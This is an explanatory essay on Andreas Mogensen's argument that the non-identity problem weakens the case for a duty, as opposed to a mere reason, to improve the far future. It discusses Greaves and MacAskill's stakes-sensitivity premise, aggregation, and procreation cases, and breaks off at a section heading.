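# Does the non-identity problem undermine a duty to improve the long-term future? Mogensen's "Staking Our Future"

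## The case for a duty to the far future, and the problem of who will exist

Longtermism is the view that people today should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend the stronger view that our best options are usually those that are best for the far future, and that we ought to choose them because so much is at stake. Andreas Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future* (2019), grants the first claim but disputes the second. Improving the far future changes who will live in it. The people in the better future would not otherwise have existed, so the improvement leaves no particular person better off. Mogensen argues that, for this reason, improving the far future may be the best thing to do without being a duty.

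Mogensen circulated the argument as Working Paper No. 9-2019 of the Global Priorities Institute, a research institute in Oxford University's philosophy faculty. He rejects one of Greaves and MacAskill's premises outright, but he calls his own account of why the best future might not be obligatory *prima facie* plausible and in need of further scrutiny. He was replying to an unpublished draft of their paper, so the wording he quotes differs slightly from the text they released in September 2019.

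### What is best and what one must do

Consequentialists hold that one should always do whatever has the best consequences. Many other moral philosophers think that an act with the best consequences can still be wrong, or can be right but optional.

An act can be wrong because it violates a side-constraint, a moral limit on what one may do to people even for a better outcome. Suppose a guest at a party could take a wealthy stranger's wallet and send the cash to famine relief, where it would do far more good. Most people still think the guest may not take the wallet.

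A prerogative is a permission to give one's own interests more weight than they have from an impartial standpoint. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, illustrate the idea with a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond and fetch her football. The child's joy would outweigh the passer-by's annoyance at ruined clothes, so wading in would have the best consequences. Even so, one might well think that the passer-by may refuse.

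If there are side-constraints and prerogatives, an act can be best without anyone having to do it. Longtermism therefore comes in two versions. Axiological longtermism (axiology is the theory of what is good or better) is the claim that, in many choices, the best option in prospect is the one with the best prospects for the far future. "In prospect" means judged by the chances at the time of choosing, not by what happens afterwards. Deontic longtermism is the claim that, in many choices, we ought to choose the option with the best prospects for the far future. The far future begins at some distant date, though the exact date matters little. Mogensen uses the year 2312 as an illustration, while Greaves and MacAskill suggest a hundred years from now, or even a thousand.

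### Why so much might be at stake

The case for axiological longtermism starts from the idea that all the consequences of an act count, and count just as much whenever they occur. Greaves and colleagues imagine a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture a hundred years from now. It seems clear that one should save the two. Very few moral philosophers accept discounting future well-being merely because it comes later. Even at one per cent a year, such discounting would make someone's suffering a thousand years from now count for less than a twenty-thousandth as much as the same suffering today.

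The other half of the case is an estimate of how many people will live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill suppose a one per cent chance that civilisation lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. That gives an expected future population of a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>), not counting anyone who settles in space.

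They then put the comparison between two actions into a formula. Let the near future last *t* years and the whole future *T* years. Let ΔS be the average yearly difference in value between the actions during the near future, and ΔL the average yearly difference after that. The total difference is

*t* · ΔS + (*T* − *t*) · ΔL.

A one per cent chance of a billion years is an expected ten million years, 100,000 times the length of the first century. So the far-future term is the larger one if ΔL exceeds a hundred-thousandth of ΔS.

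That requirement is modest, but an action meets it only if its effects last, and most effects fade. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a putting green in a high wind, where the ball rolls about unpredictably until it drops into a hole and stays there. Human extinction would be one such hole, and a world government whose constitution fixes the terms of political life indefinitely might be another. Someone who can change the odds of the world ending up in one such state or another can have a lasting effect on the far future.

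Elliott Thornley, in the institute's *Summary* of the later version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, reports their estimate that spending $250 billion on strengthening healthcare systems would lower the risk of extinction over the next century by about one in 2.2 million. They regard 10<sup>24</sup> as a reasonable minimum for the expected future population once space settlement and digital minds are taken into account. On that figure, each $100 spent produces around 200 million extra lives in expectation, while the same $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives. The ratio can remain very large even if one doubts every input.

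### From stakes to duty

The figures alone don't show that anyone has to act on them. To get from what is best to what we ought to do, Greaves and MacAskill use what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. Its central idea is that a sensible morality becomes more consequentialist as the stakes rise. If the same child in the pond were drowning, the passer-by would no longer be permitted to stay dry. Greaves and MacAskill point to Britain in the Second World War, when people were plausibly obliged to live frugally, part from their families and risk their lives, though they would not ordinarily be obliged to do any of these things. They also cite Kant's notorious view that one may not lie even to save a friend's life, which critics count against his theory because it takes no account of what is at stake.

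The premise has changed over time. In September 2019 it was that when the stakes are very high, constraints and prerogatives "tend to be outweighed", so one ought simply to do whatever is best. Mogensen, working from the earlier draft, calls the premise the Stakes Principle and writes "insignificant in comparison" instead of "outweighed". Both versions cover constraints and prerogatives of every kind, including grave ones, and are qualified only by the word "tend".

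In *The case for strong longtermism*, a revised version of the same paper, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) narrowed the premise considerably. It now applies only where a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint stands in the way, and any prerogatives are "comparatively minor". In those circumstances, one ought to choose an option that is at least near-best. A second premise is that the most important decisions people face today meet these conditions. The clearest examples are a donor's choice of where to give money already set aside for charity and a graduate's choice of career. Both people can help the far future without violating anyone's rights and with at most a modest sacrifice.

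A person can accept this version of the premise and still believe that torture is always wrong, or that a parent may always save their own child first. Greaves and MacAskill explicitly deny that good long-run effects would have justified the guillotine. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*, calls the premise "extremely modest" for this reason.

The narrower wording of the 2021 premise may avoid some of Mogensen's objections to the general principle, but his main example still applies to it. In that example, a woman chooses which of two possible children to conceive, and Mogensen allows that she may be equally well off either way. She has no side-constraint to respect and no sacrifice to make. Mogensen asks whether the extra value of one option still creates a duty to choose it. The 2021 premise, like the 2019 one, implies that it does if the extra value is large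 enough.

The paper is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad edited for Oxford University Press. Its central thesis has not changed since 2021. Floris (2026), writing on whether present and distant future people have equal moral status, quotes the chapter's definition of strong longtermism as the view that our effect on the far future is "the most important feature of our actions today", the same words used in the 2021 paper.

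### The non-identity problem

Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm. If that person's parents had conceived a month later, or in most cases even a moment later, a different egg or sperm would have been involved, and someone else would have been born. Even small acts can change when people conceive. Rhys Southan, in the institute's *Summary* of Mogensen's paper, gives the example of crossing a street and making a stranger pause. The pause slightly shifts the stranger's day, and with it the timing of later events, including conceptions. The children who result then affect other people's timing. Derek Parfit, who brought the problem to prominence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), asked his readers how many of them would have been born if nobody had invented railways or cars.

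Large policies change who will exist across whole populations. Parfit imagined a community that must choose between conserving its resources and depleting them. If it depletes them, people will live slightly better for a while, and then, for a long time, much worse than people would have under conservation. The two policies lead to different jobs, journeys and marriages, so after enough generations nobody alive under one policy would ever have existed under the other.

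Suppose that someone living in the depleted world centuries later has a harder life than people would have had under conservation, but one that is still worth living, meaning that it is good for them on the whole. Depletion does not seem to have made this person worse off, because under conservation they would never have existed. The same is true of everyone else alive at the time. Depletion looks like a bad choice, yet it does not seem to have been worse for the people who live with its effects. The non-identity problem is how to judge choices like this one, which determine both who will exist and how well they will live.

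Parfit resisted the conclusion that depletion is no worse by proposing the Same-Number Quality Claim. In Mogensen's statement of it, if two populations are equal in number, the one with the higher average well-being is better, other things being equal, whether or not they contain the same people. Suppose that ten billion people will live in some future century whichever of two policies we adopt, but that no one would exist under both. Average well-being on some scale would be 60 under the first policy and 80 under the second. The second outcome is better by Parfit's principle, although there is no one for whom it is better.

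The principle ranks outcomes. Whether anyone has a duty to bring about the higher-ranked one is a further question.

### Where the two subjects meet

The extinction figures above count every life that never begins as a loss. Many philosophers reject that assumption. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and if humanity dies out early, nobody is worse off for never having been born. Philosophers who hold these views would reject the premise of any argument for longtermism that depended on the value of extra people.

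Greaves and MacAskill therefore have a second route, which is to raise the average well-being of future people, assuming that the future population will be large and roughly the same size whatever we do. One of their 2019 examples assumes a one per cent chance of a transition to a world government this century. A billion dollars of well-aimed grants would raise well-being in an average life under that government by 0.1 per cent, with a 0.1 per cent chance of the effect lasting until the end of civilisation. With a quadrillion lives to come, $10,000 of those grants does as much expected good as saving 100 lives, while the same money given to a leading malaria charity saves about three. That ratio of roughly thirty-five to one is large but far from astronomical, and it rests on guesses that could each be wrong by a factor of ten. In the 2021 version, their main example is steering the development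 of artificial superintelligence, where they take the stakes to be much higher.

This route has broad support on the question of value, since almost anyone can agree that if future people will exist, it is better that they live well than badly. The exceptions are "narrow" person-affecting views, on which no two outcomes with different people in them are comparable. Greaves and MacAskill think this result counts strongly against those views.

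But raising average well-being while holding numbers roughly fixed is a same-number choice on a vast scale. In real decisions the numbers match only approximately and the results are uncertain, but these decisions resemble the textbook cases in the respect that matters to Mogensen, because the choice determines which people will exist, and those who get the better lives would otherwise not have lived. This seems to weaken the comparison with the drowning child. A particular child loses her life if the passer-by walks on, whereas if the present generation neglects average well-being in the year 3000, the people alive then lose nothing by it, though they may live less well than others would have. Focusing on average well-being therefore makes axiological longtermism easy to accept, but it also leads to the kind of case in which a duty is hardest to explain.

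Greaves and MacAskill anticipated the objection that value might lose its power to override other moral considerations when it depends on changing who exists. They trace the idea to Parfit and do not mention Mogensen's paper in answering it. They reply that nearly all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and that any serious climate policy will change which people those are. Anyone who denies duties in non-identity cases therefore risks denying that concern for people's welfare gives today's society any obligation to fight climate change, a position they regard as clearly incorrect.

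This is a serious problem for Mogensen's side, since few people could comfortably accept the conclusion. But the argument appeals to an unwelcome result without identifying where the reasoning behind it goes wrong. Greaves and MacAskill also put the point more cautiously in 2021 than in 2019. In the earlier paper, the objector denies that governments are *ever* obliged to take significant action on the climate. The later paper refers only to obligations that arise from welfare, which leaves open whether a duty to act on climate change could have some other basis.

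## Does enough value at stake always create a duty?

Mogensen's first argument is against the Stakes Principle itself and doesn't depend on the non-identity problem. The principle applies when "the axiological stakes are high", which Mogensen says could mean two things. It could mean that the stakes are high enough to make constraints and prerogatives insignificant by comparison. The principle is then true by definition, but we can't use it to settle a case, because we would already have to know that the constraints and prerogatives were insignificant. Or it could mean only that a lot of value is at stake. "A lot" is vague, but on this reading the principle has real content. It implies that if one option is better by a large enough amount, we have a duty to choose it, which Mogensen thinks is false.

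### Jones and the World Cup

His counterexample comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is lying under electrical equipment in the transmitter room of a television station, and it is giving him painful shocks. We can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match, which has an hour left. Many people think we ought to free him at once, however many viewers would miss the rest of the match.

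The viewers' enjoyment is presumably good. Mogensen assumes that goodness has the Archimedean property: for any two goods *a* and *b*, some number of units of *a* is more valuable than one unit of *b*. If so, leaving the match on is the better outcome when the audience is large enough, and a still larger audience can make it better by any amount. Yet it seems that we ought to free Jones. Mogensen needs only the weaker claim that we are *permitted* to free him. The Stakes Principle implies that freeing him would be wrong, which is hard to believe even for someone who doubts that we must always free him.

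One could avoid this conclusion by denying that leaving the match on is ever the better outcome. Perhaps annoyance, however many viewers feel it, is never as bad as an hour of electric shocks. Freeing Jones would then be both best and right, and the case would not threaten the principle. Mogensen answers with a spectrum argument, a kind that Alastair Norcross and Larry Temkin have discussed at length. Suppose we could relieve either Jones or a larger number of people in slightly milder pain. Surely it would be better to relieve the larger group. The same reasoning applies when we compare that group with an even larger one in slightly milder pain, and so on.

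Mogensen gives no figures, but suppose that each group is twice as large as the one before and that each member's suffering is a fifth less intense. If Jones's suffering scores 100, the series begins with

1 person at 100, 2 people at 80, 4 people at 64, 8 people at 51,

and after 21 steps it reaches about 2.1 million people at less than 1. A harm that small might be no worse than missing the end of a football match, and a World Cup match has far more than two million viewers. The scores are only an illustration. The argument itself needs just two premises: that it is better to help the larger group at each step, and that "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). It follows that sparing enough viewers is better than sparing Jones. Temkin and Stuart Rachels have questioned whether "better than" is transitive, but Mogensen thinks it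 very hard to deny.

### Why the argument stops at "better"

The same series might seem to prove too much. At each step, helping the larger group looks like what we *ought* to do as well as what would be better. If "ought" were transitive too, we would have to leave Jones where he is. Mogensen replies that it isn't, using a case that Johann Frick adapted from Frances Kamm. A train is heading towards five people, and there are three things one might do:

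| Option | The five | The one |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the train | Live | Dies |
| Do nothing | Die | Unharmed |
| Push the one into the train's path, which stops it | Live | Survives with terrible injuries and a life barely worth living |

If the choice is between diverting the train and doing nothing, one ought to divert it, so that one person dies instead of five. If the choice is between doing nothing and pushing, one ought to do nothing, at least if it is wrong to use someone's body to stop a train. If "ought" were transitive, it would follow that one ought to divert the train rather than push. But that isn't true, because pushing is better for the one, who would otherwise die, and no worse for the five, who live either way.

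This shows that "ought" is not transitive in general. It doesn't show where the chain from Jones to the viewers breaks, and the cases are rather different, since helping a group in Jones's series never involves using anyone's body. But "partially aggregative" views, such as Alex Voorhoeve's, offer an explanation. On these views, we may add people's claims together against a stronger claim only if each is strong enough to be relevant to it. Emma Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives the example of adding claims together to save ten people from quadriplegia instead of one from death. Headaches are never relevant to a death. In Jones's series, each group's claims are relevant to those of the group before it, but a viewer's claim isn't relevant to Jones's. That would explain why we ought to help the larger group at every step and yet ought not to leave Jones for the sake of the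 viewers.

A defender of the original Stakes Principle could point out that the word "tend" allows for exceptions. But then we would need a further reason to think that the far future isn't one of them.

The narrower 2021 premise doesn't clearly avoid the example either, since the case doesn't seem to involve a serious side-constraint or a weighty prerogative. Leaving the match on means failing to help Jones, just as we fail to help anyone we pass over to help someone else. The person at the switch makes no sacrifice either way. The premise requires only an option that is at least near-best, but if the audience is large enough, freeing Jones is far from the best option.

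Its defenders could say that Jones's claim to be rescued is itself a side-constraint. This would stretch the term, and it would be risky for longtermists because a patient with a treatable illness might have the same kind of claim on a donor. It would be better to limit the premise to cases where each person on either side stands to gain a similar amount. Transmitter Room would then be no objection, and the argument for longtermism would still hold if each future person stood to gain as much as each person alive today.

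### Tiny chances for very many people

It isn't obvious that they do. In the draft that Mogensen read, Greaves and MacAskill noted that a typical longtermist project offers each of an enormous number of possible people a very small chance of a significant benefit. In their world-government example, each person's chance would be one in 100,000. If a tiny chance of a large benefit counts as a trivial benefit, future people are like the football viewers, and a patient we could save today is like Jones.

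Mogensen thinks that Transmitter Room refutes the Stakes Principle, but he doesn't rest his case against deontic longtermism on it. One complication is that, because of the non-identity problem, our actions may not benefit future people at all. He also thinks that nobody should take the underlying rule seriously. Suppose that we can either treat one dying patient or vaccinate the whole population against the disease. The vaccine only slightly reduces each person's risk of death, so the rule implies that we must treat the patient, even if vaccination would save millions or trillions of lives. It might be reasonable to give some priority to an identified person over a statistical one, but not absolute priority.

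Curran thinks aggregation matters much more than this. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, published in the 2025 volume that Greaves and colleagues edited, she sets aside the non-identity problem. She grants that future people have the same sort of complaints about their well-being as people alive now, but argues that these complaints are still very weak. If she is right, deontic longtermism faces a serious objection even if Mogensen is wrong about non-identity.

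Her framework is contractualism, Scanlon's theory that an act is right if a principle that no one could reasonably reject permits it. People can object to a principle only because of how it affects them, and we must compare their complaints one by one instead of adding them up. Curran applies the theory to a case that she calls Chancy Treatment. A hundred million people each have a 0.005 per cent risk of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would reduce the risk to zero. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment is 99.999 per cent certain to cure him. We can't do both. The expected number of lives saved by the pill is

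100,000,000 × 0.00005 = 5,000,

compared with about one for the treatment.

Contractualists disagree about how to measure complaints when there is risk. On the *ex ante* view, a person's complaint depends on how a choice affects their prospects. Each of the hundred million can complain of a one-in-20,000 risk of death, while Arthur can complain of almost certain death. His complaint is stronger than any of theirs, so we should treat Arthur. Mogensen's vaccination example is aimed at this kind of verdict, and Curran acknowledges that the pill closely resembles many existing public health policies.

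On the *ex post* view, what matters is how people will actually fare, whoever they turn out to be. If the risks are independent, the number of deaths without the pill will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 5,000. Thousands of people would then have a complaint as serious as Arthur's. Contractualists can allow us to save the greater number when individual complaints are equally strong, so here they can choose the pill.

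But many of the risks that longtermists care about, such as a supervolcanic eruption, are not independent. Curran therefore considers a version of the case in which everyone shares a single 0.005 per cent risk, so that either all hundred million people die or nobody does. The pill still saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but there is no possible outcome in which 5,000 people die. Instead, there are a hundred million possible complaints of death. Curran discounts each by 99.995 per cent, because the pill makes so little difference to the chance of that death. Each complaint then has about a twenty-thousandth of the strength of a complaint about certain death, so Arthur's is again the strongest. She concludes that contractualists will often have to regard spending on the far future as impermissible when they could meet strong claims today, whereas Mogensen argues only that such spending isn't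 required.

The vaccination example doesn't rebut this version of her argument. A vaccination campaign that will actually save millions of people creates millions of strong *ex post* complaints. So someone can favour vaccination over treating one patient and still favour Arthur when the risks are linked.

Curran argues that allowing some aggregation doesn't help the longtermist much either. She proposes that a smaller complaint is relevant to a larger one only if a person could permissibly avoid the smaller harm and let someone else suffer the larger one. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road. Visibility is poor, so there is a very small chance that a car will kill him if he crosses. It would still be wrong for him not to cross. A tiny risk of death is therefore not relevant to a near-certain death, and we can't add up a hundred million such risks to outweigh Arthur's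 claim.

To avoid this, Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to Curran that we first ask whether the harms themselves are comparable, then add up the complaints, and discount for probability only at the end. Death is relevant to death, so the linked version of Chancy Treatment would again give us the equivalent of 5,000 deaths against one. Curran replies with the case of a new flight path that would shorten many journeys but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk of death from a falling plane. If we ignored the size of the risk when deciding which complaints were relevant, shorter journeys could never count against a death, and we would have to forbid the flight path however small the risk. That seems absurd, but it shows only that this alternative fails.

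Curran raises a more serious problem for her own view. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a nearby city. We can either pay for an engineering project that would remove the danger or save Donald, a patient in another city who will otherwise die. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, and most people would think a government should choose it, but Curran's reasoning seems to favour saving Donald.

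Curran suggests that we should assess whole programmes of disaster prevention instead of single projects. Even if each project will probably make no difference, a large programme may be almost certain to save somebody. But if each project removed a separate 0.05 per cent risk of disaster, a programme would need about 6,000 projects to have a 95 per cent chance of preventing even one disaster. The reply works better for floods and earthquakes, which happen often. As Curran notes, it would also let us justify a useless project by adding it to a programme that was already worthwhile.

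She also suggests that the probabilities are low for different reasons in the two cases. We know how to design buildings that withstand earthquakes, and the main uncertainty is whether an earthquake will happen. Over a long enough period, it probably will. But we don't know how to have much influence on the far future, and considering a longer period doesn't make our efforts more reliable. There are exceptions, such as leaving money in trust. Even if this distinction explains why we should build earthquake-resistant buildings, it doesn't explain why we may neglect a one-off danger to ten million people. The volcano case therefore gives us some reason to doubt the limits on aggregation themselves. Curran takes this possibility seriously, and suggests that there may be no consistent moral theory that gives the right answer both in cases like Jones's and in cases of catastrophic risk.

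### Is the duty to help others limited?

Charlotte Unruh, a philosopher at the University of Southampton, questions the connection between value and duty more directly. In her chapter in the same volume, *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, she says the stakes-sensitivity argument depends on a kind of "constrained utilitarianism", on which we always have a duty to help others unless a prerogative outweighs it. She thinks deontologists, who deny that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, can reject this view. Our duty of beneficence, or duty to help others, may be limited by its nature.

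Unruh draws here on David Wiggins's criticism of W. D. Ross, who counted a general duty to promote the good among our moral duties. Wiggins replies that a beneficent person helps a particular individual or supports a particular cause, rather than simply trying to increase the amount of good in the world. Their duty usually depends on who they are, whom they could help, and what commitments they already have. On Unruh's view, we should help others often enough, but we have considerable freedom to decide how. We needn't choose the option that does the most good, even if it wouldn't require much sacrifice. Someone who supports a local school might therefore do all that beneficence requires without giving anything to reduce the risk of extinction. Very high stakes in the far future wouldn't change this, because beneficence doesn't require us to do as much good as possible.

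Chappell replies by asking what this view implies when helping requires no sacrifice. Suppose someone is drowning in a pond, and your finger is resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to rescue them. You lift your finger without pressing the button, and explain that the rescue wouldn't have advanced the cause of music, your personal commitment. This is clearly not decent. Chappell concludes that everyone's interests give us at least some reason to help them, whatever our own projects are.

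He then adds a second button, which would support the arts, and supposes that only whichever button you press first will work. Some people might think you may now support the arts and let the person drown, but you clearly have to press the original button if it would prevent a genocide. So even if we have some freedom to favour the causes we care about, we lose it when enough is at stake. Chappell also thinks a good person would want to do the better thing whether or not we call it a duty.

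These cases are a strong objection to the view that we may always choose freely between ways of helping, but they are less of a problem for a more moderate view. *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy* argues that our autonomy can permit us to choose between options that are valuable in different ways. That can be true even if we constantly have reasons to help distant strangers that are strong enough, other things being equal, to make it wrong not to help. Unruh could also say that saving a drowning person falls under a separate duty of rescue, stricter than the general duty of beneficence, but she would then have to explain why protecting people in the far future doesn't fall under it too.

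The non-identity problem might explain this, because pressing Chappell's button makes particular people better off, and improving the far future does not. Chappell doesn't think this difference matters. He argues that when we avoid creating a miserable life, we can do so for the sake of the person who would have lived it, and he sees no reason why we couldn't likewise create a happy life for a possible person's sake. But someone could accept everything he says about the drowning person and the genocide and still disagree with him about this.

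## Must one create the happier of two possible people?

Mogensen's main argument concerns a case he calls Conception or Delay. Hiroko plans to conceive a child and learns that she has an infection too mild to notice. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, the infection will clear and she will have a sighted child, who will be a different person. Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life go less well, and readers who doubt this can substitute a condition that does.

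Many people think Hiroko ought to wait. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better and that she has a moral reason to wait, but he doubts that she has a duty to. He admits that this is mildly counterintuitive, but it is much easier to believe than the view that waiting wouldn't be better.

Mogensen deliberately leaves out of the case the fact that money spent on the far future could instead help people alive today. If we have no duty to create the happier person when nobody else has a claim on us, we surely have none when somebody does.

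### Shifting the burden of proof

The argument against a duty comes from David Boonin's 2014 book on the non-identity problem. It compares Hiroko's choice with two others, in which delaying would mean having no child at all.

| Choice | If she conceives now | If she delays | Common judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conception or Delay | A blind child | A different, sighted child | She ought to delay |
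| Blind child or none | A blind child | No child | She may conceive now |
| Sighted child or none | A sighted child | No child | She may delay |

So it is permissible for Hiroko to have a blind child rather than no child, and to have no child rather than a sighted one. Why, then, would it be wrong for her to have a blind child rather than a sighted one?

This would be a proof if "permissible rather than" were transitive, but Mogensen shows that it isn't. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch. You may try to save someone's life at great risk to yourself rather than keep the promise. You may also play video games rather than attempt the rescue. But you may not play video games rather than keep the promise, because the danger excuses you only from attempting the rescue.

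The three common judgements about Hiroko could therefore all be true. Mogensen argues that this kind of pattern is surprising, so anyone who accepts it needs to explain it, as we can in the lunch case. He considers three explanations and rejects them all.

One explanation is that it would be too demanding to forbid Hiroko to have a blind child when her only alternative is to have no child, whereas if she could wait a year instead, she would still become a mother. Mogensen replies with a case in which Hiroko would be equally well off whatever she did, because she would find as much meaning in some other project as in motherhood. It still seems permissible for her to have the blind child.

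Another explanation is that Hiroko must wait because the outcome would be better. Mogensen replies that we don't generally have to bring about the best outcome. It is plausibly better for a happy, sighted child to exist than for no child to exist, yet Hiroko isn't required to have one.

This second point is weaker than it looks. Philosophers who see no value in adding happy people can still say that Hiroko must choose the better outcome when doing so requires no sacrifice, and that having a sighted child isn't better than having none. They can't say that having no child is exactly as good as having either child, because then having one child would be exactly as good as having the other. They would need to say that having no child can't be ranked precisely against having one. That view about value is controversial, but it would explain all three judgements.

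The third explanation, from Elizabeth Harman, is that you harm a person if you cause them to exist in a state that involves pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they couldn't have existed in any other state. So Hiroko harms her child by conceiving now. The difficulty is that she does the same harm when her only alternative is to have no child. Harman answers that in the original case, but not in this one, Hiroko has another option with similar benefits and no similar harm.

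Mogensen doesn't think we have a duty to choose one option over another just because it would bring the same benefit without the harm. Suppose a doctor can perform a life-saving operation on only one of two patients. One would have a painful recovery and the other a painless one. The doctor may save either of them.

Mogensen later suggested, discussing the same kind of case, that it would be unfair for one patient to lose any claim to help because of some pain after surgery, and that flipping a coin might be fairer. But this explanation requires two people who both need the operation, and Hiroko's possible children are not existing people who need help. Harman could limit her principle to cases in which nobody is competing for the benefit, and the doctor's case would then not be a counterexample.

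### If she has a child at all

Perhaps Hiroko needn't have a child, but if she does, she must have the one with the better life. This conditional duty fits all three judgements, and there are similar duties elsewhere in morality. Joe Horton's "all or nothing problem", which Theron Pummer discusses in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), is about two children who face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, sacrifice your arms to save one child, or sacrifice your arms to save both. It seems you may do nothing, because losing your arms is a lot to ask, but it would be wrong to save only one.

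Horton's case is particularly relevant to the version of Mogensen's argument in Southan's summary. In that version, Hiroko makes a single choice between having a mildly happy child, a gloriously happy child and no child. Southan finds it hard to see how having the mildly happy child could be wrong, given that she may have no child instead of the gloriously happy one, and may have the mildly happy one instead of none. But the same reasoning would permit saving only one of Horton's children. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, accounts for such cases with a rule that an option is wrong if it loses to any one alternative, however well it does against the others.

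Pummer's earlier paper contains an answer to one objection to a conditional duty. The duty seems to imply that if Hiroko refuses to wait, she ought to have no child, since having none is permissible and having the blind child is wrong. This would conflict with the judgement that she may have a blind child rather than none. But suppose you can save a hundred children by pressing a button that drops you to your death in a pit of red-hot coals. A second button would do the same and also save another child's foot. You may press neither, and it would be wrong to press the first. Yet it would be absurd to tell someone who isn't going to save the foot that they ought to let the hundred children die.

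So a conditional duty makes sense, but Horton's example doesn't show that Hiroko has one. In that example, you may do nothing only because saving the children requires a sacrifice. If it required none, you would have to save both. Mogensen has stipulated that having a child would involve no overall sacrifice for Hiroko, and most people still think she may choose not to have one. Also, a child dies in Horton's case if you save only one, whereas the sighted child never exists if Hiroko conceives now.

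In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Johann Frick (2020) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on burdens. He thinks our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. Similarly, you have no reason to make a promise just because you could keep it, but once you have made it, you have a reason to keep it. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) call the central principle "wide-scope", meaning that the reason applies to a whole "if" statement. Hiroko has a reason to make it true that, if she creates someone, that person's life is worth living. She can comply by having a happy child or by having no child.

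Mogensen's assumption that all the options are equally good for Hiroko does not answer this. The harder question for Frick is how a reason about one child can guide a choice between two. If Hiroko conceives now, her child will have a life worth living and couldn't have had a better one, so she has done everything she could for that child's sake. Frick intends his theory to deal with the non-identity problem too, but it then needs a further principle about *whichever* child she has, and Mogensen could reasonably ask what justifies that principle.

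Longtermists could appeal to a duty to ensure that the people who exist have better rather than worse lives, if there is such a duty. It would apply to us because there will almost certainly be people in the next few centuries whatever we do. But it would not require us to prevent extinction for the sake of people who would otherwise never exist.

### Hiroko's authority over her own body

In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell (2016) gives a different explanation of why Hiroko is permitted not to have a child. He argues that it is good for people with very happy lives to come into existence, but that a duty to procreate would be far too demanding. Pregnancy alone, he says, is arguably more demanding than giving up a kidney.

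Mogensen assumes that Hiroko is equally well off either way. This answers the objection that a duty would make her worse off, but it doesn't answer Chappell's objection. Chappell says that even people who would be glad to have children have no duty to do so, because each of us has authority over our own body and the central projects of our life, and a duty can intrude on that authority without making us any worse off. He compares a duty to have sex, which would be unacceptable even if the person would have enjoyed the sex.

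A duty to wait would also intrude on Hiroko's control over her body, but less than a duty to become pregnant would, and some people will think the intrusion small enough to be acceptable. If it isn't, then Mogensen is right that she may conceive now, but little follows from that about the far future, because a government can decide how to spend money on the long term without telling anyone when to have children.

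Mogensen therefore needs a case in which creating people doesn't involve anyone's body. People's intuitions about such cases conflict. Chappell imagines that a colony of flourishing people will pop into existence in a distant, inaccessible realm unless you pick and eat a particular apple. He thinks eating it would plausibly be wrong. Pummer imagines a button that would create a woman called Eve, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering, without burdening anyone. He thinks you have no duty to press it, because if you don't, Eve will never exist to complain.

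The cases aren't quite parallel, because eating the apple prevents a whole colony from existing, while leaving the button alone only fails to create one person. Chappell chose a case of prevention so that he could compare it fairly with the duty *not* to create a miserable child. Surveys haven't settled the matter either. Dean Spears reported that nearly three quarters of participants in one study saw a reason to create a person just because that person would be happy, but Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears’s ‘The Asymmetry of Population Ethics’*, argues that confounding factors make the study invalid. In any case, Mogensen accepts that there is such a reason but denies that there is a duty.

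We could add to Pummer's example a second button that would create someone else with eighty years of happiness. If you may press neither button, may you press Eve's? This is Boonin's challenge again, but here we can't appeal to anyone's authority over their body. On Pummer's view, we can have a duty not to create a life because of the suffering in it, but never a duty to create one because of its happiness. Pummer therefore thinks we can have a duty to choose a better future population if the people in the worse one would suffer more. But neither of these lives contains any suffering, so the same reasoning gives you no duty to choose the longer one.

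### From one child to the whole future

Even if Hiroko may conceive now, it doesn't obviously follow that we may neglect the far future, where vastly more is at stake. Mogensen tries to show that it does follow by imagining that Hiroko faces the same choice many times. If she may have the child with the lesser life once, she may presumably do so each time. It also seems that she may decide in advance to do so every time. The lost value grows in proportion to the number of choices, so it has no upper limit.

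Suppose the sighted child's life would be worth 80 on some scale, and the blind child's 70. After *n* choices, the total loss is

10 × *n*.

In Greaves and MacAskill's world-government example, the 0.1 per cent gain would total 80 trillion across a quadrillion lives worth 80 each. Hiroko's plan loses the same amount after eight trillion choices, and would lose more if she continued.

An act can be permissible once but wrong if you do it every time. A man may skip any particular visit to his father in a nursing home, but he may not skip all of them, because the missed visits add up to neglect of one person. Hiroko's choices don't seem to add up in this way, since each of her children is a different person with a good life. She also gains nothing by refusing to wait. If her reason to wait doesn't create a duty even when nothing counts against it, it is hard to see why a trillion such reasons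 together would.

But this assumes that nothing counts against waiting, which is false if Chappell is right. A duty to choose the better life eight trillion times would intrude on Hiroko's authority over her own body eight trillion times. Repeating the choice increases the intrusion as much as the value, so it can't show what we should do when only the value increases. A single policy that improved a quadrillion lives might not intrude on anyone's body. To show that we could permissibly reject such a policy, Mogensen needs a case like Eve's, with a single decision between two enormous populations.

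### Above and below normal

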